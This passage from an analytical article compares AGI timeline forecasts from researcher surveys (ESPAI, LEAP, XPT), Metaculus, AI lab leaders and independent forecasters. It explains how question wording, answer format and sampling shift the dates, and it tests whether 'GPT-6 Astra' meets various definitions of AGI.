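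In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition, asking new respondents when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than any human worker, so it should have produced an earlier date, but the result was 2060, compared with 2058 when the team applied the same method to the 2016 answers.

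This comparison isn't an experiment, because different people answered in different years. Researchers' forecasts might have moved to later dates in the meantime, hiding the effect of the easier definition. A group of 49 people who answered in 2016 and got the old definition again in 2019 gives a hint of this. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. Another possibility is that respondents don't read definitions closely and answer a general question about human-level AI. That would also fit the tasks and occupations result, where the definitions are almost the same but one prominent word differs.

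### Pooling the two milestones

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers into a single forecast. Because more people answered about HLMI, he resamples the FAOL answers so that the two count equally. He also fits curves that pass exactly through the three points each respondent gave, which the original method doesn't guarantee. He then takes the median of the curves, whereas AI Impacts took the mean.

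On the 2023 data, the result is a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date that most people quote.

He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and much less sure about using the median. The choice between median and mean matters because opinion on FAOL is so divided. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' curves fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so their mean is somewhere in the middle, where few respondents are. When the combined FAOL forecast reaches 50% in the 2110s, it therefore doesn't mean that the typical researcher thinks the odds are even.

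His main argument for pooling is that readers will otherwise choose the date they prefer. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

One objection is that if tasks and occupations are different things, 2073 is the date of neither. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the two forms of answer, although they differ by 17 years, and that someone who objects to one kind of pooling should object to both. He accepts that someone who rejects both could go further and say that expert opinion on the date is unstable or undefined. The range of answers gives that view some support, since the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

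The pooled date is probably more useful as a warning about the 2047 headline than as a forecast, because it depends on giving equal weight to two questions and nobody has a strong reason to think the truth is halfway between their answers.

### How much of the gap between groups is wording?

These effects are large compared with the differences between researchers, platforms and lab leaders. Metaculus forecasters put the first general AI system in 2030. The researchers' latest HLMI date is 12 years later, and their FAOL date is 68 years later.

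The gap between researchers and Metaculus also depends on the form of the answer. In 2023, researchers who named years for HLMI gave a wait of 17 years, those who gave probabilities gave 34, and the combined figure was 24. If the 2024 answers split in the same proportions, the combined wait of 18 years would become about 13 and 25 years, or 2037 and 2049. Researchers' forecasts would then be seven years later than Metaculus's if they all named years and 19 years later if they all gave probabilities.

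The researchers give a later date than Metaculus in every version of the question, but the gap ranges from seven to 68 years depending on the wording.

Part of the gap between researchers and lab leaders could come from the form of their predictions. An executive who says "2028" is naming a year, which is closer to the question form that makes researchers' dates earlier, while half of the ESPAI answers are in the other form. By the same rough split, this might account for about five years of the gap. The comparison is loose because executives usually don't say what probability they attach to the year.

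We can't tell from these experiments whether wording causes the order of the groups, because AI Impacts varied the wording only among AI researchers. Forecasters and executives might also give later dates when asked about occupations. If so, asking all three groups about occupations would make all their dates later, and the gap could stay the same.

Large gaps can also appear with identical wording. In 2016, researchers with degrees from Asia and those with degrees from North America gave dates 44 years apart for the same HLMI question.

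### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios for 2030

Wording can also mislead the people who report a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and can resolve most customer complaints. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and writes prize-worthy novels.

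Experts predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the actual state of AI. On average, they predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances that experts gave to the scenarios themselves.

Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. In the LEAP question, two panelists with very different beliefs could both answer 23%:

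- One is certain that opinion will be split in 2030 and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. She sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it.
- The other sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everybody will choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

The institute's original sentence accurately describes the second panelist but badly misdescribes the first. If panelists reported their average expectation, the 23% is only the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario.

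The phrase "best match" also made the forecasts harder to interpret. Panelists had only three options, so the slow scenario would still be the closest if AI barely improved by 2030. A 28% forecast for the slow scenario therefore includes futures with much less progress than that scenario describes. One critic thought even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, while a researcher at the institute said some people thought it had already happened. When people disagree that much about what a description means, two panelists who give the same answer may expect quite different things.

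The institute's researcher defended the design, arguing that nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, but the institute can score forecasts of the panel's later verdict and so reward accuracy. The institute did correct its wording, however, as a reader noted in an update to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

One of the same critics cited a much larger wording effect from a survey the institute published in 2023, which was about existential risk rather than AGI dates. According to the critic, respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

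The second version changed both the unit and the examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of anchoring. The institute's researcher called it a problem of measuring very small probabilities, distinct from framing effects in general. People have little feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and examples can change their answers greatly. People can more easily picture the number of years until AGI, and the largest effect of wording on those estimates in ESPAI, between asking about tasks and asking about occupations, is about fourfold.

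## The same question put to different groups

To find out whether the groups disagree even when the wording is the same, researchers have to ask them the same question at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice for AGI, in a tournament in 2022 and in its LEAP panel in 2026. Neither produced a separate date for the heads of AI companies, so their dates have to be added afterwards.

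### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lasted four months. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, on existential risk in general, or on particular dangers such as nuclear war. They discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them, and the organizers gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2060 for decades, so for distant questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

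One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would first pass four tests. Three of them, the two-hour Turing test, the exam questions and the programming problems, come from Metaculus' list for the first general AI system. The fourth is the Atari game from Metaculus' easier list, used in place of the model Ferrari test. Hadshar places this set between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, though 80,000 Hours treats it as Metaculus' own definition of AGI.

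| Group | People who answered | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The two groups answered the same question at the same time, so neither different definitions nor the age of the forecasts can explain why their dates were 14 years apart. Ignorance of each other's arguments is also an unlikely cause after four months of discussion. In their written summaries, the teams cited impressive recent progress and the possibility that models will keep improving predictably as they get bigger, but also the possibility that this will stop and AI will need new breakthroughs. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%. The spread among the AI experts grew by 35%, although with nine people a single change of mind could cause that.

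When the tournament's forecasters made their last changes, on 31 October 2022, Metaculus put weakly general AI at 2028 and the first general AI system at 2040. The XPT system is between these two in difficulty, so Metaculus users would presumably have dated it between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was therefore at least 20 years later than Metaculus's, and the experts' at least six years later. This is probably the clearest evidence that platforms give earlier dates than experts even when the milestone and the date of the forecasts are nearly the same.

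The XPT experts may not have been typical, however. Most of them weren't AI specialists, and all had agreed to spend months on human extinction. The AI researchers who answered ESPAI the same year put HLMI at 2060, though HLMI is a harder milestone.

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey with a much more demanding definition of AGI: cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change by other means. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts 25%. Both figures are far lower than the groups' forecast dates for advanced AI would suggest, but the superforecasters were again more sceptical than the experts, despite the different definition.

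Individual superforecasters and experts were less consistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The disagreement between groups is therefore often no larger than the disagreement between one person's answers to two similar questions.

The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on one question that has since been resolved. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

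### LEAP's AGI question

By the spring of 2026, the difference between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts had almost disappeared. In LEAP's eighth wave, both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their conditional medians were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Superforecasters also predicted the earliest date on a narrower question in the same wave. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In 2025, superforecasters had predicted less progress than experts on most of the questions where the two groups differed, so they seem to have changed their minds faster than experts.

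In the earlier calculation, including the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century moved the experts' date to about 2057. The same calculation gives about 2054 for superforecasters if their forecasts are as spread out as the experts'.

Combining separate group medians in this way can mislead. Suppose a panel has only three experts, and each one's dates are as spread out as LEAP's:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if it happens | 50% date with doubts included |
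|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2035 | Not before 2100 |
| B | 80% | 2060 | About 2067 |
| C | 95% | 2050 | About 2052 |

The median chance is 80% and the median conditional date is 2050, as in LEAP, so the calculation again gives 2057. But the median of the three experts' own 50% dates is 2067. The two differ because expert A expects AGI either soon or not at all, which pulls the conditional median earlier even though A's overall date is the latest of the three. With other combinations of answers, the error goes the other way. The 2057 date is a reasonable estimate of what the panel thinks, but it could easily be wrong by several years.

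### Industry staff, academics and economists

If people at AI companies expect AGI sooner because of what they know or who they are, they should forecast faster progress than academics when both answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on 68 forecasts about AI progress from the panel's first three waves. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

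At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. The professions may therefore differ slightly, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic pattern. They say this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical and AI company employees are optimistic.

Each profession had only around 70 people, so the comparisons could have missed real differences. But group size can't explain the whole result. Experts in LEAP expect faster progress than the public, and a randomly chosen expert gives a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. If every pair of professions differed by that much, roughly a third of the comparisons should have been significant, but only 8% were. This total could still miss a gap between just two of the professions.

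The comparison also provides little evidence about staff at the companies whose leaders give the earliest AGI dates. Of the 76 industry panelists who completed those waves, only 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

None of the 68 forecasts was a date for AGI, and the institute's report on its AGI question gives a single date for all experts combined. The closest substitute is the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, which LEAP's panelists answered again in February 2026. The median computer scientist expected 15% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, compared with 20% for the median economist and 23% for the median among people from AI companies and policy organisations. The last group's figure is higher than the computer scientists', as the usual account predicts, but the ranges overlap so much that a typical computer scientist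 and a typical industry employee would give similar forecasts.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put similar scenarios to 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid by the hour, so the answers probably involved more thought than most survey answers.

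The groups again gave similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports the average chance each group gave that 2030 will look most like the moderate or the rapid scenario. Economists averaged 61%, AI experts (company staff and policy specialists together) 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. Opinions varied far more within each group. Among the AI experts, the middle half of forecasts for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

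Economists and AI experts disagreed more about the effects of rapid AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year around 2050, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different views of AI's economic effects, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. So an economist who sounds sceptical about AGI may expect the same systems at the same time as an AI researcher, but expect them to affect the economy less.

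Forecasts seem to depend at least as much on who gets recruited as on their profession. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance in the Karger study and 20% in LEAP. Superforecasters gave it 10% in one study and 15% in the other. LEAP collected its answers later on average, which may explain part of the difference.

### Milestones from easiest to hardest

If all these groups had the same beliefs about the future, harder milestones would have later dates. Ranking the milestones by difficulty is partly a matter of judgement, because they differ in how much work AI must do, how well and how cheaply it must do it, and whether the work is physical. Some comparisons are safe, though, because a machine that qualifies as HLMI could also build a model Ferrari and outperform most lawyers.

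| Milestone, easiest first | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Pass four tests that an educated person finds easy | None | 2027 |
| XPT, "advanced AI" | Pass four harder tests | None | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters), both in 2022 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass four hard tests | Building one model car | 2030 |
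| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear | None given |
| LEAP, AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | None | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and work alone for weeks | Only by directing machines | None given |
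| ESPAI, HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | All | 2042 |

Full automation of labour isn't in the table because on paper it is no harder than HLMI.

The dates depend mostly on who is answering, so they don't rise from top to bottom. Metaculus gives 2027 and 2030, while every panel or survey gives 2042 or later. The XPT experts gave 2046 for a list of tests that Metaculus now expects an AI system to pass by 2030, even with a model car added. That 2046 date is also later than ESPAI's current date for a machine that can do everything. The age of the XPT forecast explains some of this, but the disagreement between LEAP and ESPAI is harder to explain.

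### Why LEAP's date is later than ESPAI's

LEAP's experts had an easier milestone than ESPAI's researchers and answered 16 months later, yet their date is eight years later.

LEAP's conditional wording widens the gap. ESPAI's 2042 includes the views of researchers who think HLMI may never happen, so the comparable LEAP date is closer to 2057, 15 years later. But ESPAI's HLMI question tells respondents to assume no major disruption, while LEAP's doubters may have been thinking of wars or bans. If disruption is the only reason anyone doubts AGI by 2100, the comparable LEAP date is still 2050. The gap to explain is therefore between 8 and 15 years.

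The form of the answer doesn't explain the gap either. LEAP's panelists named years, and in ESPAI that form gives earlier dates. On the rough split used earlier, ESPAI respondents who named years would have put HLMI at about 2037, which widens the gap by another five years.

Part of the difference may come from how the surveys combine answers. LEAP reports the median expert's date, while ESPAI averages respondents' probability curves. Among ESPAI respondents who named years in 2023, the averaged curve put HLMI three years sooner than the median answer did. A LEAP date calculated the same way might be a few years earlier.

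LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, while ESPAI surveys only AI researchers, but this doesn't explain the 8-year gap between their dates, because forecasts hardly differ between professions in LEAP. The way the panels recruit could still matter. LEAP looks for prominent people whom policymakers might consult, and ESPAI writes to anyone with a recent paper at a leading AI venue. Two samples of the same profession can disagree by a factor of two, as LEAP's economists and Karger's do.

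LEAP's question is also about when most panelists will vote that AGI exists, and panelists may expect their colleagues to take years to accept it. A strict definition makes delay more likely, because any panelist can point to one occupation in which AI still falls short.

The XPT provides a rough check, because its forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Among those who also answered the later survey, the median superforecaster gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Drawing a straight line between the two gives about 43% by 2070. When the institute asked directly about AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster said 13%. For experts, the interpolated figure was about 62% and the direct answer was about 25%.

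The forecast of Bostrom's verdict was therefore much earlier than the direct forecast, the opposite of what the delay explanation predicts. This is only a rough test, because the direct question used a very demanding definition and Bostrom can decide faster than a majority of several hundred people. But it shows that asking about a verdict doesn't always produce a late date.

The most likely explanation is that LEAP's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical *occupation*. ESPAI respondents who are asked about occupations give a far later date (2098) than those asked about tasks (2042). LEAP's date of 2050, or 2057 with doubters included, lies between the two. If the wording has a similar effect on LEAP's panelists, their answer isn't surprisingly late, and it may even be early.

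Another pair of LEAP answers supports this. In February 2026, the median expert expected 20% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, although that scenario is also demanding and even includes robots that can work in any home or factory. Three months later, the experts' answers implied about a 20% chance (0.80 × 0.25) that most of the panel would recognise AGI by 2039. Both questions depend on the panel's later verdict, so voting alone can't explain the nine-year gap. A share of votes isn't the same as a probability, but part of the difference is probably that the panel only has to pick the closest of three descriptions for the first question, while AI must meet every requirement on a long list for the second.

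### Fitting in the lab leaders

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) comes closest to comparing lab leaders and outsiders on the same question. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, collected forecasts from people who had published at least two dates with a range of uncertainty, and plotted them under one loose definition: most purely cognitive labour can be automated better, faster and more cheaply than people can do it. This is a little easier to meet than LEAP's definition of AGI because it covers only "most" such labour, although it requires a lower cost.

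Two of the forecasters, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, run AI labs. The others include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, and the Metaculus community. The chart appears to list its 15 names from the earliest date to the latest, with Kokotajlo first, Amodei second, Hassabis fifth and Metaculus 13th. If so, the lab leaders still give earlier dates than Metaculus under a shared definition, but several outsiders give dates just as early, and some are earlier than Hassabis.

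FutureSearch matched the definitions in this comparison by judgement, and its author admits that for some forecasters the fit is "a bit of a stretch". Metaculus' question, for example, includes the model Ferrari task. The selection is also narrow, because the author left out most famous people in AI, who don't publish precise forecasts or update them. Those who do tend to think about AGI dates for a living.

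Most lab leaders can be placed on the scale only by their own words, and some of their definitions are harder to meet than others. Gizmodo reports that Amodei told an audience at Davos in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That is close to beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, so switching to LEAP's definition of AGI should hardly change his date. Sam Altman expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's term, in January 2029. If he meant the charter's "most economically valuable work", LEAP's requirement of "every" occupation would make his date later. Elon Musk was "100%" sure that by 2030 AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. That goes so far beyond LEAP's definition that switching to it would make his date earlier.

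The gap between Metaculus' two questions is the best guide to how much later people who expect AGI soon would date a harder milestone. In October 2026 the harder question, whose list of tests includes one physical assembly task, had a date about three years later than the easier one. The table below starts the lab leaders at 2028, the middle of the 2026–2029 range. It adds about three years to reach LEAP's AGI and about six to reach HLMI, which also requires all manual work. 80,000 Hours notes that robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so six years may not be enough.

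| Group | Date as stated | For LEAP's AGI | For HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| Metaculus | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| LEAP experts | – | 2050 (2057 with doubters) | – |
| ESPAI researchers | – | – | 2042 |

On these figures, matching the milestone shrinks the gap between lab leaders and ESPAI's researchers from 14 years to eight, so definitions account for a little under half of it. Against LEAP's experts, the gap shrinks from 22 years to 19, or from 29 to 26 with doubters included. Metaculus is in the middle in both columns.

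The three-year step is only a guess, but even a much larger correction wouldn't close the gap with LEAP. The biggest wording effect in ESPAI multiplies the wait by four. A lab leader who said 2028 in late 2025 expected to wait about three years, and four times that gives roughly 2037. That would leave five years between lab leaders and ESPAI's researchers, and 13 between lab leaders and LEAP's experts.

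Reading the leaders' dates as the early end of a range, as Amodei's 2026 was, narrows the gap more. It may then be fairer to compare them with the year by which experts see a 25% chance. That year is about 2042 for LEAP's experts with doubters included, 11 years after the lab leaders' restated 2031. This reading could remove the gap with ESPAI, since its researchers' 10% date for HLMI was already 2027 in the 2023 round. But it doesn't explain every early date, because Altman said that AGI would "probably" be developed by his date and Musk expressed no doubt.

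## Cases that break the order

Some surveys of people outside the labs give dates as early as those of lab leaders, and some people in the industry expect AGI later than Metaculus forecasters do. These exceptions help test the five explanations. For example, private information can't explain why people without it give early dates.

### Surveys with early dates

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

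Those percentages correspond to 23, 25, 20 and 4 people. The median respondent, the 52nd of 103, is just inside the three-to-five-year group, so the median date is about 2029. Metaculus forecasters date the first general AI system a year later, and the ESPAI researchers date HLMI 13 years later.

The definition of AGI probably explains some of this. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This definition leaves out manual work, sets no limit on cost, and requires only a wide range of tasks, whereas HLMI requires all of them. The researchers also answered 22 months after the ESPAI respondents.

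The sampling is hard to judge. Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI could take part, even if the paper was a preprint, which can appear online without review. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, which also covers the poll, explains how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. AI Impacts criticises a different and much larger survey because only 4% of the people invited replied and its organisers didn't make clear how they chose them. Cybernews' poll is open to the same criticism of its selection method, and possibly of its response rate.

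Bias in who replied can't easily account for the whole difference, though. In the poll, 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. In the earlier toy model of the research field, with a median wait of 18 years from December 2024, only about 17% of researchers expect HLMI by 2031. To produce the poll's 66%, people who expect AGI early would have to be about nine times as likely to take part as everyone else. They could believably be twice as likely, but correcting the poll for that would still leave about half of researchers expecting AGI by 2031. The poll's easier definition of AGI and its later date must therefore explain much of the gap, unless the toy model is badly wrong.

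Of the respondents, 54 (52.4%) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. In an earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Fortune reported in March 2025, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But some people who think a breakthrough is necessary still expect AGI soon. If none of the 23 respondents who think AGI exists also think it needs a breakthrough, then the other 80 include all 54 who think a breakthrough is necessary and the 45 who expect AGI within five years, so at least 19 (54 + 45 − 80) must hold both views.

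Polls at AGI conferences have also produced early dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes two of them. Most of the 21 respondents at the 2009 AGI conference expected human-level AI in the coming decades. In 2012, Müller and Bostrom collected 170 answers from several groups of experts, and the median date was 2040. More than 40% of those answers came from attendees of AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates, so the choice of groups must have made the median earlier.

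Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a better comparison in the summer of 2018. They approached random attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two of the venues ESPAI draws its sample from, and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. They asked everyone the same questions, and 164 finished the survey. One question asked when a single broadly capable system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person.

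Attendees of the human-level AI conference expected to wait less than half as long as other respondents, after adjustment for job, region and gender. If a typical ICML attendee said 50 years, a similar person at the human-level AI conference would have said about 23. Whether a respondent was a student, an academic, an engineer, an executive or a founder made no significant difference for this milestone. The sample probably contained few founders, so the survey could have missed a real effect. Still, the result fits selection well, because people who expected AGI soon had a reason to attend a conference about it, whoever employed them.

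People without any expertise can give early dates too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite a survey by Walsh, in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for HLMI. The third group was 548 online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players, and their median was 2039. These readers had no inside information and presumably little commercial interest in early dates, but they had just read about an AI success.

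In 2026, another group outside the labs gave an early date for AGI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, and they were 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. The answers of LEAP's experts, given at nearly the same time, implied only about a 20% chance by 2039.

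The practitioners are mostly current and former officials, so shares in AI companies and early access to models probably don't explain their optimism. Selection might explain it, since 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The form of the question probably also matters, because the institute asked for years, and researchers asked for years give earlier dates than those asked for probabilities.

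### Academics and industry figures

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who left Google in 2023, is the academic whom journalists most often quote for an early date. In August 2025 he called five to 20 years a reasonable bet for AGI; he had previously expected it to take 30 to 50. That range, 2030 to 2045, includes both the Metaculus date and ESPAI's date for HLMI but begins after most of the lab leaders' dates. His forecast is early for a professor, but it is at least as close to those of Metaculus users as to those of executives.

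Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal is a similar case. He is ninth of the 15 names on the FutureSearch chart. If the chart runs from early to late, his date is later than Amodei's and Hassabis's but earlier than Metaculus's.

The best-known sceptic in industry is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then started his own company. He argues that large language models won't lead to human-level AI, and he still held that view in September 2026. But in October 2024, while at Meta, he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, with a chance that it would take much longer. He pointed out that this didn't contradict Sam Altman, who had written that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, so the two men disagreed much more about the method than about the date.

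Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. By AGI he meant AI that can do any economically valuable work as well as a person, though he was willing to leave out physical work. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and was running an education start-up. His date, about 2035, is later than Metaculus's and earlier than the ESPAI researchers'.

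Pay can't explain why Karpathy and Kokotajlo give dates on opposite sides of Metaculus's. Both left OpenAI in the same year, and neither has an executive's reasons to shade his date, but Karpathy's date is later than Metaculus's and Kokotajlo's is one of the earliest of all. Karpathy's case alone seems to support the incentives explanation, since he no longer depends on OpenAI and gives a later date than his former colleagues.

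An executive can dislike the term "AGI" and still expect it early. Amodei avoids the word but gives some of the earliest dates, and Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, went further in a February 2025 interview with Patel, saying that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was just gaming benchmarks and that the real test would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. AGI might be very far off by that test, since the median AI expert in the Karger study expected the American economy to grow only about half that fast around 2050, even with rapid AI progress.

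### Differences among the lab leaders

The range 2026–2029 makes the lab leaders' dates look more alike than they are. The table gives one recent statement from each of five leaders.

| Leader | Company | When he spoke | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly within one to two years, possibly much later |
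| Sam Altman | OpenAI | October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | January 2026 | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no year given |

Only Hassabis gave a probability, so his is the only forecast here that can be compared directly with a median. It almost exactly matches Metaculus' forecast in October 2026, which was November 2030. But his milestone is probably harder to reach than Metaculus' list of tests, because "all" human cognitive capabilities would include making original scientific discoveries. Under FutureSearch's common definition, he is eight places ahead of Metaculus, so he looks like much less of an exception when the milestones match than he does on the stated dates.

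In the same month, Musk predicted a wait of at most two years and Hassabis predicted about five. All five leaders can see unreleased models, so if private information determined their dates, their labs would have to be seeing very different results. Incentives explain the dates a little better. Google's profits pay for DeepMind, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all needed money from outside investors, and Hassabis gives the latest date of the four leaders who name a year. Zuckerberg, who names no year, also has a profitable company behind him. With only five people and five milestones, many other explanations would fit equally well.

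### Forecasters outside the labs

Several independent forecasters give dates no later than those of some lab leaders, which suggests that early dates don't require inside knowledge or a stake in the industry. On FutureSearch's chart, the two people between Amodei and Hassabis are Nikola Jurkovic of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Both organisations are AI safety non-profits and don't sell AI models. They have worked closely with the labs, however, so their staff aren't complete outsiders.

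The two names after Metaculus fit the usual account just as badly. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated goal is to automate all work. Their company would seem to benefit from the belief that automation is near, yet they expect it later than anyone else on this chart. Both previously worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* names as the source of the smartest case for late dates. They seem to have brought their views from Epoch, which supports selection over incentives as the explanation, although here selection favoured late dates.

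Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also shows how one person can agree with several groups. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His 25% date matches the lab leaders' dates, his median is a few years after Metaculus's, and his 75% date is later than ESPAI's median for HLMI.

Alexander also estimates the delay between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. His median is ten years. Adding the two medians gives about 2044, though this is only an approximation. His forecasts therefore include both 2027, a date an executive might give, and 2044, a date an economist might give.

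However, his forecast isn't independent evidence. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, so his agreement with Kokotajlo adds little. The same may be true of other forecasters who read each other's work.

Independent forecasters can also give AGI dates as late as those of surveyed researchers. Superforecasters did so in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 their dates were earlier than those of LEAP's experts.

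### Is GPT-6 Astra already AGI?

In September 2026 the argument shifted from when AGI would arrive to whether it already had. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang then announced that "AGI has arrived."

The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society is associated with the AGI conference, whose attendees gave some of the earliest dates in the older polls, so it has no obvious reason to be hostile to the claim. It notes that no test for AGI is generally accepted and compares Astra's results with the many that researchers have proposed.

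The same system can get very different scores on a single test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and it must work out the goals itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard software that the organisers use for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

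The definitions used by the different groups disagree much more widely about Astra:

| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | No | It can't do every manual task better and more cheaply than people |
| LEAP, AGI | Almost certainly not | It would have to do 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it completes 72.6% of the computer tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark |
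| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Probably not | Seven weeks after Astra's release, forecasters still put the median in September 2027 |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Arguable | "Most" economically valuable work has no agreed measure |
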